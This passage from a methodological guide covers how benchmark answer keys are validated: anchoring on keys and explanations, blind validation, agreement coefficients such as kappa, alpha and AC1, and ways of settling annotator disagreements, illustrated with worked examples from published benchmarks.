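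Somebody would have to screen those explanations. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) presents a rubric that could help, covering qualities such as grammar, coherence, conciseness and plausibility. Few of the explanations rated with it were bad, and those that were failed mainly on grammar when written by experts, coherence when written by contractors and conciseness when written by language models. Screeners using a rubric like this should be able to identify the empty justifications in the trial, but a wrong key can still have a concise, coherent and plausible explanation.

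### Anchoring by keys and explanations

The main objection to showing explanations to validators is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value the judge has already seen. A validator who reads the key and a fluent explanation first may pass a bad item, as could have happened with the first draft of the gas question.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to check the same multiple-choice items either with the answer key and explanation or without them. The closest experiments concern other kinds of labels, or lay people judging the answers of AI systems.

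Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied five students with months of training in marking up the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second reviewed them, while two others corrected the output of two different computer programs. Scored against the labels written from scratch, the programs did about equally well, at 82.3% and 82.1%. But each program did better than the other when scored against its own corrected output, by 89.2% to 84.9% for the first program and 87.9% to 84.4% for the second.

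The reviewers had evidently accepted many labels that they would not have written themselves, even though the format made them approve or correct each word to discourage passive acceptance. In 57% to 64% of the cases where the versions differed, another student, who did not know which was which, preferred the labels that a person had originally written.

Suggested labels can also improve annotation. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions accepted around 70% of them and were more accurate and consistent than students who received none. The two results are compatible because leaning towards suggestions raises average accuracy if most of them are right. But a validator's job is to find the few keys that are wrong, and leaning towards the given key makes those errors harder to catch.

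The labels in these experiments came without reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding reasons in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI system's answers, some of which were wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

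Links to sources worked better, cutting agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when no explanation was given. People also agreed less often when an explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation said that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Validators are therefore more likely to catch a mistake when an explanation has sources and figures they can check than when it merely reads well.

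An earlier experiment found a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge difficult claims. On claims where ChatGPT's explanation supported the wrong verdict, workers who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers with no help. Showing arguments for both verdicts reduced this over-reliance but did not make workers more accurate overall than reading Wikipedia passages did.

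Expert validators know more than these participants and may be harder to mislead. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each condition had about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the reasoning did not noticeably help people who could already solve such problems.

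Zhu and colleagues also have a warning for benchmark makers who let models write the explanations. They used language models as raters and looked at wrong answers that the raters had missed when shown the answer alone. When the raters also saw a small model's justifications for its answers to school arithmetic problems, they caught 71.7% of these errors. After the small model was trained further to give responses that people prefer, the raters caught 60.2%, probably because the justifications for its wrong answers had become more fluent.

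### Answering first

The usual remedy is blind validation. The software should lock the validator's first answer and hide both the key and the explanation. In e-SNLI, a simple program given only the explanation identified the label 96.8% of the time, so a validator who has read the explanation has in effect seen the key.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Tampered ML* on a benchmark of paired experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published paper and a copy with a deliberate flaw. Validators chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. They then saw the key and a description of the flaw, and judged whether the item was valid.

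| Blind choice | Items | Judged valid | Judged ambiguous | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the key | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Went against the key | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Validators later accepted 46 of the 73 items on which they had chosen against the key. The description may have shown them a real flaw whose importance they had missed, or they may have deferred to it. Only one person reviewed each item, and no comparison group read the description first, so the results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

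The procedure does at least make the uncertainty visible. By the final verdicts, 166 of the 210 items (79%) were valid. If a matching blind choice is also required, 54% were. Requiring both is probably too strict, because the sample favoured items that strong models had failed and a competent person can miss a subtle flaw. But a benchmark maker who kept only the final verdicts would not know that annotators had first chosen the opposite answer on 46 of the 166 accepted items.

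A benchmark maker can also measure directly how often validators defer to an explanation. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), seven science teachers answered 64 questions and then judged whether each one tested a stated learning objective. Some of the objectives were mismatched ones chosen at random. The same method would work for explanations. The benchmark maker could plant a few items with wrong keys and fluent explanations, and count how many each validator approves.

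Requiring validators to explain only their rejections can also bias them toward accepting items, because accepting takes less work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that annotators make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort. Asking for a short reason with either verdict would make the effort more equal.

Working without a suggested answer takes longer and may be less pleasant. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators took about twice as long to choose a label for an object in an image as to confirm a proposed one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that alternatives to showing an AI system's advice and explanation at the outset reduce over-reliance but worsen the experience.

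Answering first can also anchor a validator. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers can let wrong labels pass because of their existing beliefs, and that people can cling to a first judgement despite evidence against it. A validator who has chosen C may defend it against a sound explanation. When that happens, the adjudicator should see both the writer's and the validator's reasons.

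## Measuring agreement between annotators

Anyone deciding whether to trust a benchmark needs to know how often its annotators disagreed. Papers usually report agreement as a single number, which can vary widely depending on the measure they choose. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two standard measures gave 0.42 and 0.98 for the same labels.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

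Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If two validators answer 100 four-option items blind and choose the same option on 94 of them, their raw agreement is 0.94. With three or more annotators, it is usually the share of annotator pairs that match, averaged over all items.

Some matches are luck. Two people who choose at random among four equally popular options will match on about a quarter of the items. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this with the formula

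(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. The adjustment for guessing that turned GPT-6 Astra's 93.7% into 92.1% has the same form. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate *E*.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced his kappa in 1960. It suits two annotators who have each labelled every item, using categories with no natural order. To find *E*, take the share of items to which the first annotator gave a label, multiply it by the second annotator's share for that label, and add up the products:

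*E* = Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ.

If both validators use each of the four options a quarter of the time, *E* is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.92.

When the labels are the letters of a multiple-choice test, kappa depends on how the correct answers are distributed among the letters. Suppose the writer had put most of the keys at A, so that both validators chose A 85% of the time and each other letter 5% of the time. *E* would rise to 0.73 and kappa would fall to 0.78, although the validators knew just as much and still agreed on 94 items. A benchmark maker can avoid this by shuffling the options or by fixing *E* at one divided by the number of options. Some papers call kappa with this fixed *E* "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa" (PABAK).

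### Several annotators and numerical ratings

Fleiss' kappa, which dates from 1971, suits three or more annotators. Each item needs the same number of labels, but they can come from different people. For an item with *n* labels, of which *n*ₖ are label *k*, the share of matching pairs is

Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

*A* is the average of this share over all items. *E* is Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of all labels, across all annotators, that are *k*.

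In the HEART-Bench audit, the three blind validators were unanimous on 157 items and split two to one on 19. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of validators agrees, so *A* is (157 + 19/3) / 176, or 0.93. If they used the four letters equally often, kappa is about 0.90.

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, devised alpha for messier data. It allows any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels, and can treat a near miss as better than a wild one. Its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement:

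α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn from the whole pool. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference.

Suppose two validators rate the clarity of four items from 1 to 5, and their pairs of ratings are (1, 2), (2, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 5). They match on only two items, and treating the ratings as unordered categories gives an alpha of 0.36. Weighting disagreements by the squared difference between ratings raises alpha to 0.91, because both validators found the same two items unclear and the same two clear.

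*Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) matches the coefficient to the type of data, using Fleiss' kappa for yes-or-no labels on whether a sentence is valid in a country's dialect and alpha with squared differences for ratings of how dialectal the sentence is. *A Large and Balanced Corpus for Fine-grained Arabic Readability Assessment* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure can change the result. Its annotators placed sentences on a 19-level scale and chose exactly the same level only 61.4% of the time. But they were less than one level apart on average, and kappa weighted by the squared size of each disagreement was 0.81.

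In their survey of these coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue that weighted measures like alpha may suit many language-annotation tasks better than kappa, but that weighting makes the value even harder to interpret. Weights are useful for ratings of difficulty or clarity, but they make no sense for the answers to a multiple-choice question, where option A is no closer to B than to D.

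### When almost every item gets the same label

Validators often judge whether an item is valid instead of answering it, and they judge most items valid. Suppose two validators check 100 items. They agree that 92 are valid and 2 are invalid. Of the remaining six, each validator rejects three that the other accepts.

| | Second says valid | Second says invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First says valid | 92 | 3 |
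| First says invalid | 3 | 2 |

Raw agreement is 0.94, as it was with the four options. But each validator called 95% of the items valid, so *E* is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give almost the same value.

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or one of the "paradoxes of kappa". Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 that is more stable in such cases. It estimates chance agreement as

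*E* = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*q* − 1),

where *q* is the number of categories and *p*ₖ is the average share of labels in category *k*. This *E* shrinks as one label comes to dominate, while kappa's grows. For the two validators it is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.93.

The validators' job was to find bad items, and they were not very consistent at it. Of the eight items that at least one of them rejected, both rejected two. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt that kappa is misleading here and that AC1 corrects it. The table below adds a pair of validators who each reject 5% of the items at random.

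| Labels | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind answers, four equally used options | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Verdicts of the two validators | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Random verdicts, 5% invalid (average result) | 0.905 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

AC1 is 0.90 even for people who have not looked at the items. It summarizes reasonably well how often two annotators give the same label, but when the labels are this lopsided, it is little help in judging whether they can tell good items from bad ones. Kappa is better for that, although a few labels can change it a lot. It would have been 0.65 if the validators had both rejected two of the six disputed items, and −0.04 if they had disagreed on the two items that both rejected.

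The problem appears in real benchmarks too. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, built 2,209 questions that take several steps to answer and can be read in more than one way. For example, a question about the company that makes the "Mustang" could mean Ford's car or Fender's guitar. Annotators checked a sample of 60 questions, and an appendix gives these results for three of the checks:

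| What annotators judged | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the long answer was informative | 0.978 | 0.907 |
| Whether the question was ambiguous as intended | 0.978 | 0.589 |
| Whether the long answer was sound | 0.989 | −0.006 |

The first two rows have the same average agreement but very different kappas. The third row has the highest average agreement, yet its kappa is below zero. A single dissenting vote can produce this result. If three annotators give 180 verdicts on 60 questions and 179 of them are "yes", average agreement is 0.9889 and chance agreement is 0.9890, so kappa is slightly negative.

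Park and colleagues correctly attribute the negative value to a prevalence effect rather than real disagreement. But a sample with only one "no" gives no evidence that the annotators would recognise an unsound answer. Testing that would require showing them more unsound answers.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main text gives a kappa of 0.92 for ambiguity and 0.95 for the long answer, but doesn't explain why these differ from the appendix. The paper reports five annotators, but the appendix figures fit three. It defines "majority agreement" as at least three annotators agreeing. When five people give yes-or-no verdicts, at least three always agree, so majority agreement must be 100%, but the appendix reports 98.9% for ambiguity.

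*SalamahBench* handles the same problem better. Its annotators labelled each of 1,440 model responses as one of six varieties of Arabic, and nearly all were in Modern Standard Arabic. The paper reports raw agreement of 98.12%, a kappa of 0.419, a PABAK of 0.977 and an AC1 of 0.981, and explains why kappa is so much lower. It also gives a 95% confidence interval for each figure. The interval for kappa runs from 0.231 to 0.590, so the estimate is uncertain even with 1,440 responses, because so few of them are in the rarer varieties.

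A low kappa can also reflect frequent disagreement. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a benchmark on anxiety in Arabic social media, two annotators labelled 1,000 posts with a kappa of 0.378, almost the same as the two validators' 0.37. But the annotators' raw agreement was only 51.1%, compared with 94% for the validators. The most common disagreements all involved a catch-all category, and on the 513 posts that neither annotator had put there, kappa was 0.514. Readers could not see the difference between the two cases from the kappas alone. They could see it from the full table of who gave which label, which takes up little space for two annotators and a few categories.

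### Agreement on wrong answers

None of these coefficients uses the correct answer, so none measures accuracy. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that annotators who are wrong tend to give different wrong answers.

If two annotators answer four-option items independently, and each has a 50% chance of being right on any item, both are right on 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the items. If their errors are spread evenly over the three distractors, each annotator picks any given distractor one time in six, so both pick the same distractor on 3 × (1/6)², or 8.3%, of the items. They therefore agree on a third of the items, and three-quarters of the answers they agree on are right.

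If each item instead has one very tempting distractor and all the errors fall on it, the annotators are still both right 25% of the time, but they also both choose the same wrong answer 25% of the time. They agree on half the items, and only half of the agreed answers are right.

| Each annotator's accuracy | Errors | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spread evenly | 33% | 0.11 | 75% |
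| 50% | All on one distractor | 50% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | Spread evenly | 81% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| 90% | All on one distractor | 82% | 0.76 | 98.8% |

The kappas are calculated on the assumption that the annotators use all four letters equally often. For the weaker pair, a tempting distractor triples kappa but makes the agreed answers less trustworthy. This is a problem for benchmark makers, because good distractors are supposed to be tempting. The distractor has little effect on the stronger pair, which is a good reason to pay for annotators who know the subject.

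Even strong annotators are rarely independent, though the table was calculated as if they were. They have read the same textbooks and tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are easy and two annotators both get them all right. The other 20 are like the question about Reno and Los Angeles, and on each of them an annotator has an 80% chance of giving the popular wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one. On average, the annotators will agree on 93.6 items, for a kappa of 0.91. The agreed answer will be wrong on 12.8 of those items, and a majority vote with a third annotator of the same background would usually confirm it.

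Low agreement, for its part, does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because an item can have two defensible answers.

### How benchmark papers report agreement

Many papers report too little about agreement for readers to interpret it. *Toxic language detection* (2023) reviewed Arabic datasets for detecting abusive language and found that 15 of the 54 with manual labels gave no information on agreement. A few others gave a value without naming the coefficient. Without the name, a value of 0.9 could be a kappa or an AC1, and AC1 can be that high even when two annotators aren't paying attention.

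Papers that name the coefficient often calculate it on a small part of the data. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice contradictions between product images and the accompanying text. Two annotators independently reviewed each of its roughly 14,700 questions, but the paper reports agreement for only 10% of them, on which the annotators agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. *H2HMem* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents remember conversations between people, also used two annotators for each question and reported agreement for 10% of the data. Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 for the questions and 0.83 for the images in the conversations.

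A 10% sample can be adequate, but its precision depends on how many items it contains and how many of those get the rarer labels. The CrossCheck-Bench sample contains nearly 1,500 questions, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.90. The H2HMem sample contains only about 224. If its annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts and used each about equally often, the interval around 0.79 would run from roughly 0.71 to 0.87. If 95% of the verdicts were favourable, it would run from about 0.60 to 0.98. Neither paper gives an interval, and readers cannot calculate one for H2HMem because its paper does not report raw agreement either.

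CrossCheck-Bench reports only one kappa for 15 tasks. Some are yes-or-no questions about logos, and others are four-way choices about a seller's intentions. Expert accuracy ranged from 82.1% to 99.5% across tasks, so annotators probably agreed much more on some tasks than on others. A separate kappa for each task would show which questions need another look.

Even when calculated correctly, the usual intervals account for chance variation in which items were sampled. As Gwet pointed out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), they ignore variation in which annotators were chosen. Two other graduate students might have agreed more or less often, and extra labelling by the original two can't show whether they would have.

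Benchmark makers can also apply an agreement figure to data it wasn't measured on. For *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024), three annotators marked the answers to 50 questions in English passages, and their agreement was 0.81 on a measure designed for text spans. The paper assumes that the Arabic annotation was just as good because the Arabic guidelines were based on the English ones. That is plausible, but having a second annotator mark 50 Arabic questions would have tested it.

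A more serious problem arises when the overall agreement figure includes judgements that have little to do with the answer key. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a family of Arabic language models and a multiple-choice test on Arabic cooking. A model wrote the questions from recipes, and three annotators judged each question's relevance to the recipe, the correctness of the keyed answer, the uniqueness of the options, and how subjective the question was. The report gives an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 and calls this "strong reliability".

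The separate figures are much less comfortable:

| Judgement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the recipe | Perfect agreement |
| Subjectivity | 0.67 |
| Correctness of the keyed answer | 0.49 |
| Difficulty | 0.25 |

*Jais 2* deserves credit for publishing a breakdown of annotator agreement, though it gives no figure for the uniqueness of the options. The value relevant to whether the answer keys are right is 0.49. The perfect agreement on relevance does not measure this. The low value may be partly a prevalence effect, since most of the keys were presumably correct, but the report does not give the raw agreement that would show this.

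Pooling judgements on different questions can also raise a coefficient artificially. Suppose the two validators with a kappa of 0.37 also judge whether each of their 100 items is subjective. Both say "no" to 92 items, both say "yes" to 2, and they split on 6, so kappa is again 0.37. But pooling all 200 judgements makes "yes" and "no" equally common, which lowers *E* to 0.5 and raises kappa to 0.88. The validators get credit for agreeing that most items are valid and that most are not subjective, which nobody doubted. The Jais Team's report does not explain how the judgements were combined, so pooling may have affected the 0.81.

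An agreement coefficient calculated after annotators have discussed their disagreements mostly measures whether the discussion reached a conclusion, since by then they will agree on nearly everything. A milder form of this problem arises when researchers compare annotators with a label that those annotators helped to choose. In the Arabic readability corpus, the annotators met after each round and settled on a joint level for every sentence. Their original labels matched the joint level 72.4% of the time but matched one another only 61.4% of the time. The lower figure is the better guide to what a new annotator would do working alone.

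Both *SalamahBench* and *Beyond the Keyword* state that agreement was measured before any disagreements were settled. The annotators for *Beyond the Keyword* also worked without seeing each other's labels or any model output. The H2HMem paper says that a senior researcher led discussions of disagreements, but not whether the kappas come from before or after those discussions.

### Where the thresholds come from

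Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The usual scale comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described these divisions as arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing their example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis.

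Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.8. These cut-offs also began as a working rule, which he and his colleagues adopted for a study of television violence in the late 1960s. Neither scale was derived from evidence about how many labels are wrong at a given level of agreement.

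Researchers do not always apply the labels for kappa values consistently. The H2HMem paper calls its kappa of 0.83 for images "substantial", but it calls a kappa of 0.84 between an AI judge's scores and human scores "near-perfect", citing Landis and Koch. Both values belong in the top band of their scale. The choice of coefficient can matter even more than inconsistent labelling. On the same scale, agreement on the Arabic varieties in *SalamahBench* is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

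With some strong assumptions, a kappa can be converted into something more useful. If two annotators are equally accurate, make independent errors, spread them evenly over three distractors and use the four letters equally often, then

κ = ((4*a* − 1) / 3)²,

where *a* is the accuracy of each annotator. A kappa of 0.8 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 92%, and 0.67 to about 86%.

Whether 92% accuracy is good enough depends on how the benchmark maker uses the labels. If two annotators label a sample, reach a kappa of 0.8, and then divide the remaining items between them, about 8% of the answer keys for those items will be wrong. If both annotators answer every item and the benchmark keeps only those on which they agree, about 0.2% of the keys will be wrong. Because the same kappa can lead to such different error rates, no single threshold suits both methods.

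The conversion also fails when annotators share a misconception. The imaginary pair who had trouble with the same 20 items had a kappa of 0.91, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 97%, but their real accuracy was 84%. To find out how many keys are wrong, a benchmark maker has to check a sample of them against something other than another annotator's opinion, such as a calculation, an experiment or a map.

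## Validation rounds and how disagreements are settled

Benchmark makers can seldom check every answer against outside evidence such as a map or an experiment, so they mostly rely on additional annotators to check the answers. They run one or more validation rounds, then apply a rule to items the validators disagree on. The design of the rounds and the rule both affect which faults stay in the benchmark.

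### What a round can catch

A round exposes different faults depending on what the validators see.

| Validators see | Faults they can find | Faults they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stem and options | Ambiguous wording, a second right answer, a mistyped key | Bad reasoning behind a right key |
| The key and explanation too | Slips in a calculation, false facts, unstated assumptions | Readings of the stem that the writer never considered |
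| The source of the item too | A key that contradicts the source | A stem that nobody could answer without the source |
| Other validators' answers and reasons | Misreadings and oversights | Errors that all the validators share |

Validators who see the key may also drift towards it, which is why they should commit to an answer first.

The validators' background matters as much. The gas item has a tempting option D, "It rises by a factor that depends on the starting pressure." A careful reader with no physics could spot a typing error. A physics teacher would probably read "pressure" as the writer did and pass the item, while an engineer who reads gauges would object. A second physics teacher would add little, so the benchmark maker would do better to pay someone who knows the subject from a different job.

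Some validation rounds let validators revise an item, while others only let them accept or reject it. Allowing revision saves good questions that would otherwise be rejected over one careless word. But nobody has answered the new wording blind, and the person who proposed it may already know the key, so the revised item needs another round with fresh validators.

In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let annotators correct spelling and formatting in Urdu exam questions while answering them. When two annotators edited the same field differently, the researchers kept the longer edit. This rule is probably harmless for typing errors, though the longer edit isn't always better.

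### When validators miss the key

Three biologists who answered 300 questions from *OmniVCBench* blind chose the key on 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7% of them. Those questions had already passed a review in which three other PhD-level biologists independently judged 7,923 candidates, and the benchmark kept only the 6,077 that all three approved. The reviewers reached the same verdict on 93.15% of the candidates, which made the review look very reliable.

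The reviewers judged candidate questions, presumably with the reference answers in view. The second group saw only a figure, a question and six options, and had to find the answer themselves, which is harder than accepting a reasonable one.

The scores alone can't show whether the cause is hard questions, faulty items or careless annotators, but other results in the paper help to narrow it down.

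The two stronger annotators chose the same option on 249 (88.0%) of the 283 questions that all three answered. One of them matched the key on only 214 of the full 300, so the two must have agreed on an option other than the key on at least 35 questions. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the five distractors, there would have been about four such questions.

Good distractors could explain why the two annotators chose the same option against the key, since *OmniVCBench* built its distractors from mistakes that models had made on the same questions. The annotators may also have shared habits in reading figures, or the option they chose may have been right. These questions are the best place to start looking for wrong keys in this benchmark.

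Scores also varied with the type of question. The best annotator matched the key on 87.4% of questions about the mechanism behind a result, but on 60.5% of those asking for a hypothesis to test next. The paper acknowledges that a defensible alternative answer can go beyond the published interpretation, so some hypothesis questions may have more than one good answer. The annotators also did not see the captions and surrounding text that the keys were based on. If a question depends on that text, its key can agree with the source but not follow from the figure.

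A further experiment changed only the distractors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, scored 57.3% on the same 300 questions with their original distractors, and between 87.7% and 95.3% when other models wrote new distractors for the same stems and keys. Most of the difficulty for this model therefore comes from the original distractors, which may be very tempting or may include correct answers.

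The best annotator's blind choices matched the key on 224 of the 300 questions, which is evidence that those keys are right. The other 76 keys could still be right or wrong, so the human scores don't measure the share of correct keys. Settling them would require showing the annotators the keys and captions for the questions they missed and asking whether they stand by their answers. The appendix with the human scores reports no such follow-up, although it would have been a small job, since the annotator with the middle score missed 86 questions.

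### Majority vote

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to go with the majority. Suppose three validators each make the right yes-or-no decision about an item 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the items. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose that each validator is still right on 80% of the items, but a common misconception makes all of them wrong on the same 10%, and their other errors are independent. The majority of three is then right on only 86.9% of the items.

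| Validators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, half of each validator's errors shared | Majority right, all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80.0% |

If nine validators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is highly accurate. But if they all share half of their errors, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many people vote.

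Voting can even reduce accuracy. On a question like the one about Reno and Los Angeles, each validator might have only a 20% chance of being right. A majority of three would then be right 10.4% of the time, so a single validator would be more accurate.

### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers. The method goes back and forth between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators' error rates:

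1. For each item *i*, set *T*ᵢⱼ, the probability that the true answer is *j*, to the share of annotators who chose *j*.
2. Average *T*ᵢⱼ over all items to estimate *p*ⱼ, the share of items whose true answer is *j*.
3. For each annotator, estimate how often they answer *l* when the truth is *j*. Add up *T*ᵢⱼ over the items on which they answered *l*, and divide by the sum of *T*ᵢⱼ over all the items they answered.
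4. Update *T*ᵢⱼ. Multiply *p*ⱼ by each annotator's estimated chance of giving the answer they actually gave if the truth were *j*. Then rescale the results so that the probabilities for the item add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

This can work without a key because reliable annotators agree with one another more often than unreliable ones do. Suppose Anna agrees with Ben on 63.5% of yes-or-no items and with Carl on 63.5%, while Ben and Carl agree on only 54.5%. If their errors are independent, and each annotator is equally reliable on good and bad items, the only accuracies above 50% that fit these figures are 95% for Anna and 65% for each of the others.

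Suppose Anna rejects an item that Ben and Carl accept. If good and bad items are equally common, the odds that the item is bad are (0.95/0.05) × (0.35/0.65)², or about 5.5 to 1. The model therefore classifies the item as bad, although a majority vote would have accepted it. If only 10% of items are bad, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1, and the model classifies the item as good.

For multiple-choice questions, it makes more sense to use a simpler version that estimates one accuracy for each annotator rather than a separate error rate for each letter, because option A in one item is unrelated to option A in the next. Either version needs many labels from each annotator, since a few dozen give only a rough estimate of reliability.

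The assumption of independent errors is a more serious weakness. Annotators who share a misconception often agree, so the model overestimates their accuracy. For the biologists who answered *OmniVCBench*, a one-accuracy model fitted to how often each pair agreed would put the two stronger annotators at about 94%, but they matched the key on 71.3% and 74.7% of the questions. Either many of the keys are wrong or the two annotators made many of the same mistakes, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

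### Two rounds of exchanged reasons

Voting and weighting use only annotators' labels, not their reasons. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) point out that even sophisticated methods of combining labels fail on very hard problems where most crowd workers are wrong. They propose that workers exchange arguments, so that one person with a good reason can persuade several who have overlooked it.

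*LSR-Ben* uses written arguments to settle its labels. Its items are step-by-step solutions that language models wrote to science and logic problems, and the task is to find the first wrong step. Three trained annotators separately mark that step, if there is one, and give the type of error and the reason. If they are not unanimous, two cross-validation rounds follow:

1. Each annotator sees the others' conflicting labels and reasons, and either accepts them or writes a rebuttal.
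2. If the annotators still disagree, they read one another's rebuttals and decide whether to revise their labels.

A label needs the support of at least two of the three annotators, or the benchmark makers discard the solution.

A second round makes annotators consider replies to the arguments they gave in the first. In an invented example, a solution to the gas item begins by stating that pressure is proportional to temperature, and later divides 127 by 27. One annotator marks the opening statement as the first error, while the other two mark the division. In the first round, the two write that the statement is true for temperatures in kelvin. The annotator who marked the statement replies that the solution had already defined its temperatures in Celsius, and the other two must consider this in the second round.

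The makers also dropped every solution that annotators judged correct but whose final answer differed from the reference answer. Overall, they discarded about 15% of the solutions.

Dropping those solutions was reasonable, because either the annotators or the reference answer had to be wrong, but it also discarded possible evidence of wrong keys. *LSR-Ben* takes its science problems from MMLU-Pro, where the hawk problem had a wrong key. A solution that correctly reached 209.1 metres would not have matched that key. Careful annotators would have found no wrong step in it, so the makers would have discarded it. A list of such cases would have been a good place to look for other wrong keys in MMLU-Pro.

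Full agreement on the solutions that *LSR-Ben* kept ranged from 72.0% for mixed logical reasoning to 92.1% for inductive reasoning. The reported overall figure of 76.4% does not match these results, which average about 81%. The table leaves out three-way splits, which the makers had already discarded, and seems to count labels after annotators exchanged reasons, so it is a poor guide to how often they agreed at first.

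Annotators agreed less often on faulty solutions than on sound ones. In mixed logical reasoning, all three agreed on 63.5% of the faulty solutions and 80.5% of the sound ones. This is unsurprising, because annotators can agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where it goes wrong.

*LSR-Ben* does not report how many labels changed in each round, or whether the changes were improvements. An annotator may change a label because the other two have the better argument, or only because they are the majority. Agreement rises in both cases, but if the other two are wrong, the annotator may replace a correct label with an incorrect one.

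### Whether discussion raises accuracy

Experiments on tasks with known answers can show whether discussion improves accuracy or only agreement. On a difficult language task, Drapeau and colleagues had some crowd workers justify their answers and others reconsider theirs after reading arguments from people who disagreed. Individual workers' accuracy improved by 20%, and by more when the researchers counted only workers who wrote complex explanations. The full procedure was also much more accurate than simpler forms of voting at a range of budgets.

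*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single exchange of written arguments with live conversation, in which workers could answer each other's points. On a yes-or-no task about relations stated in a text, average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier argument systems. On a task with several options, inspired by the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

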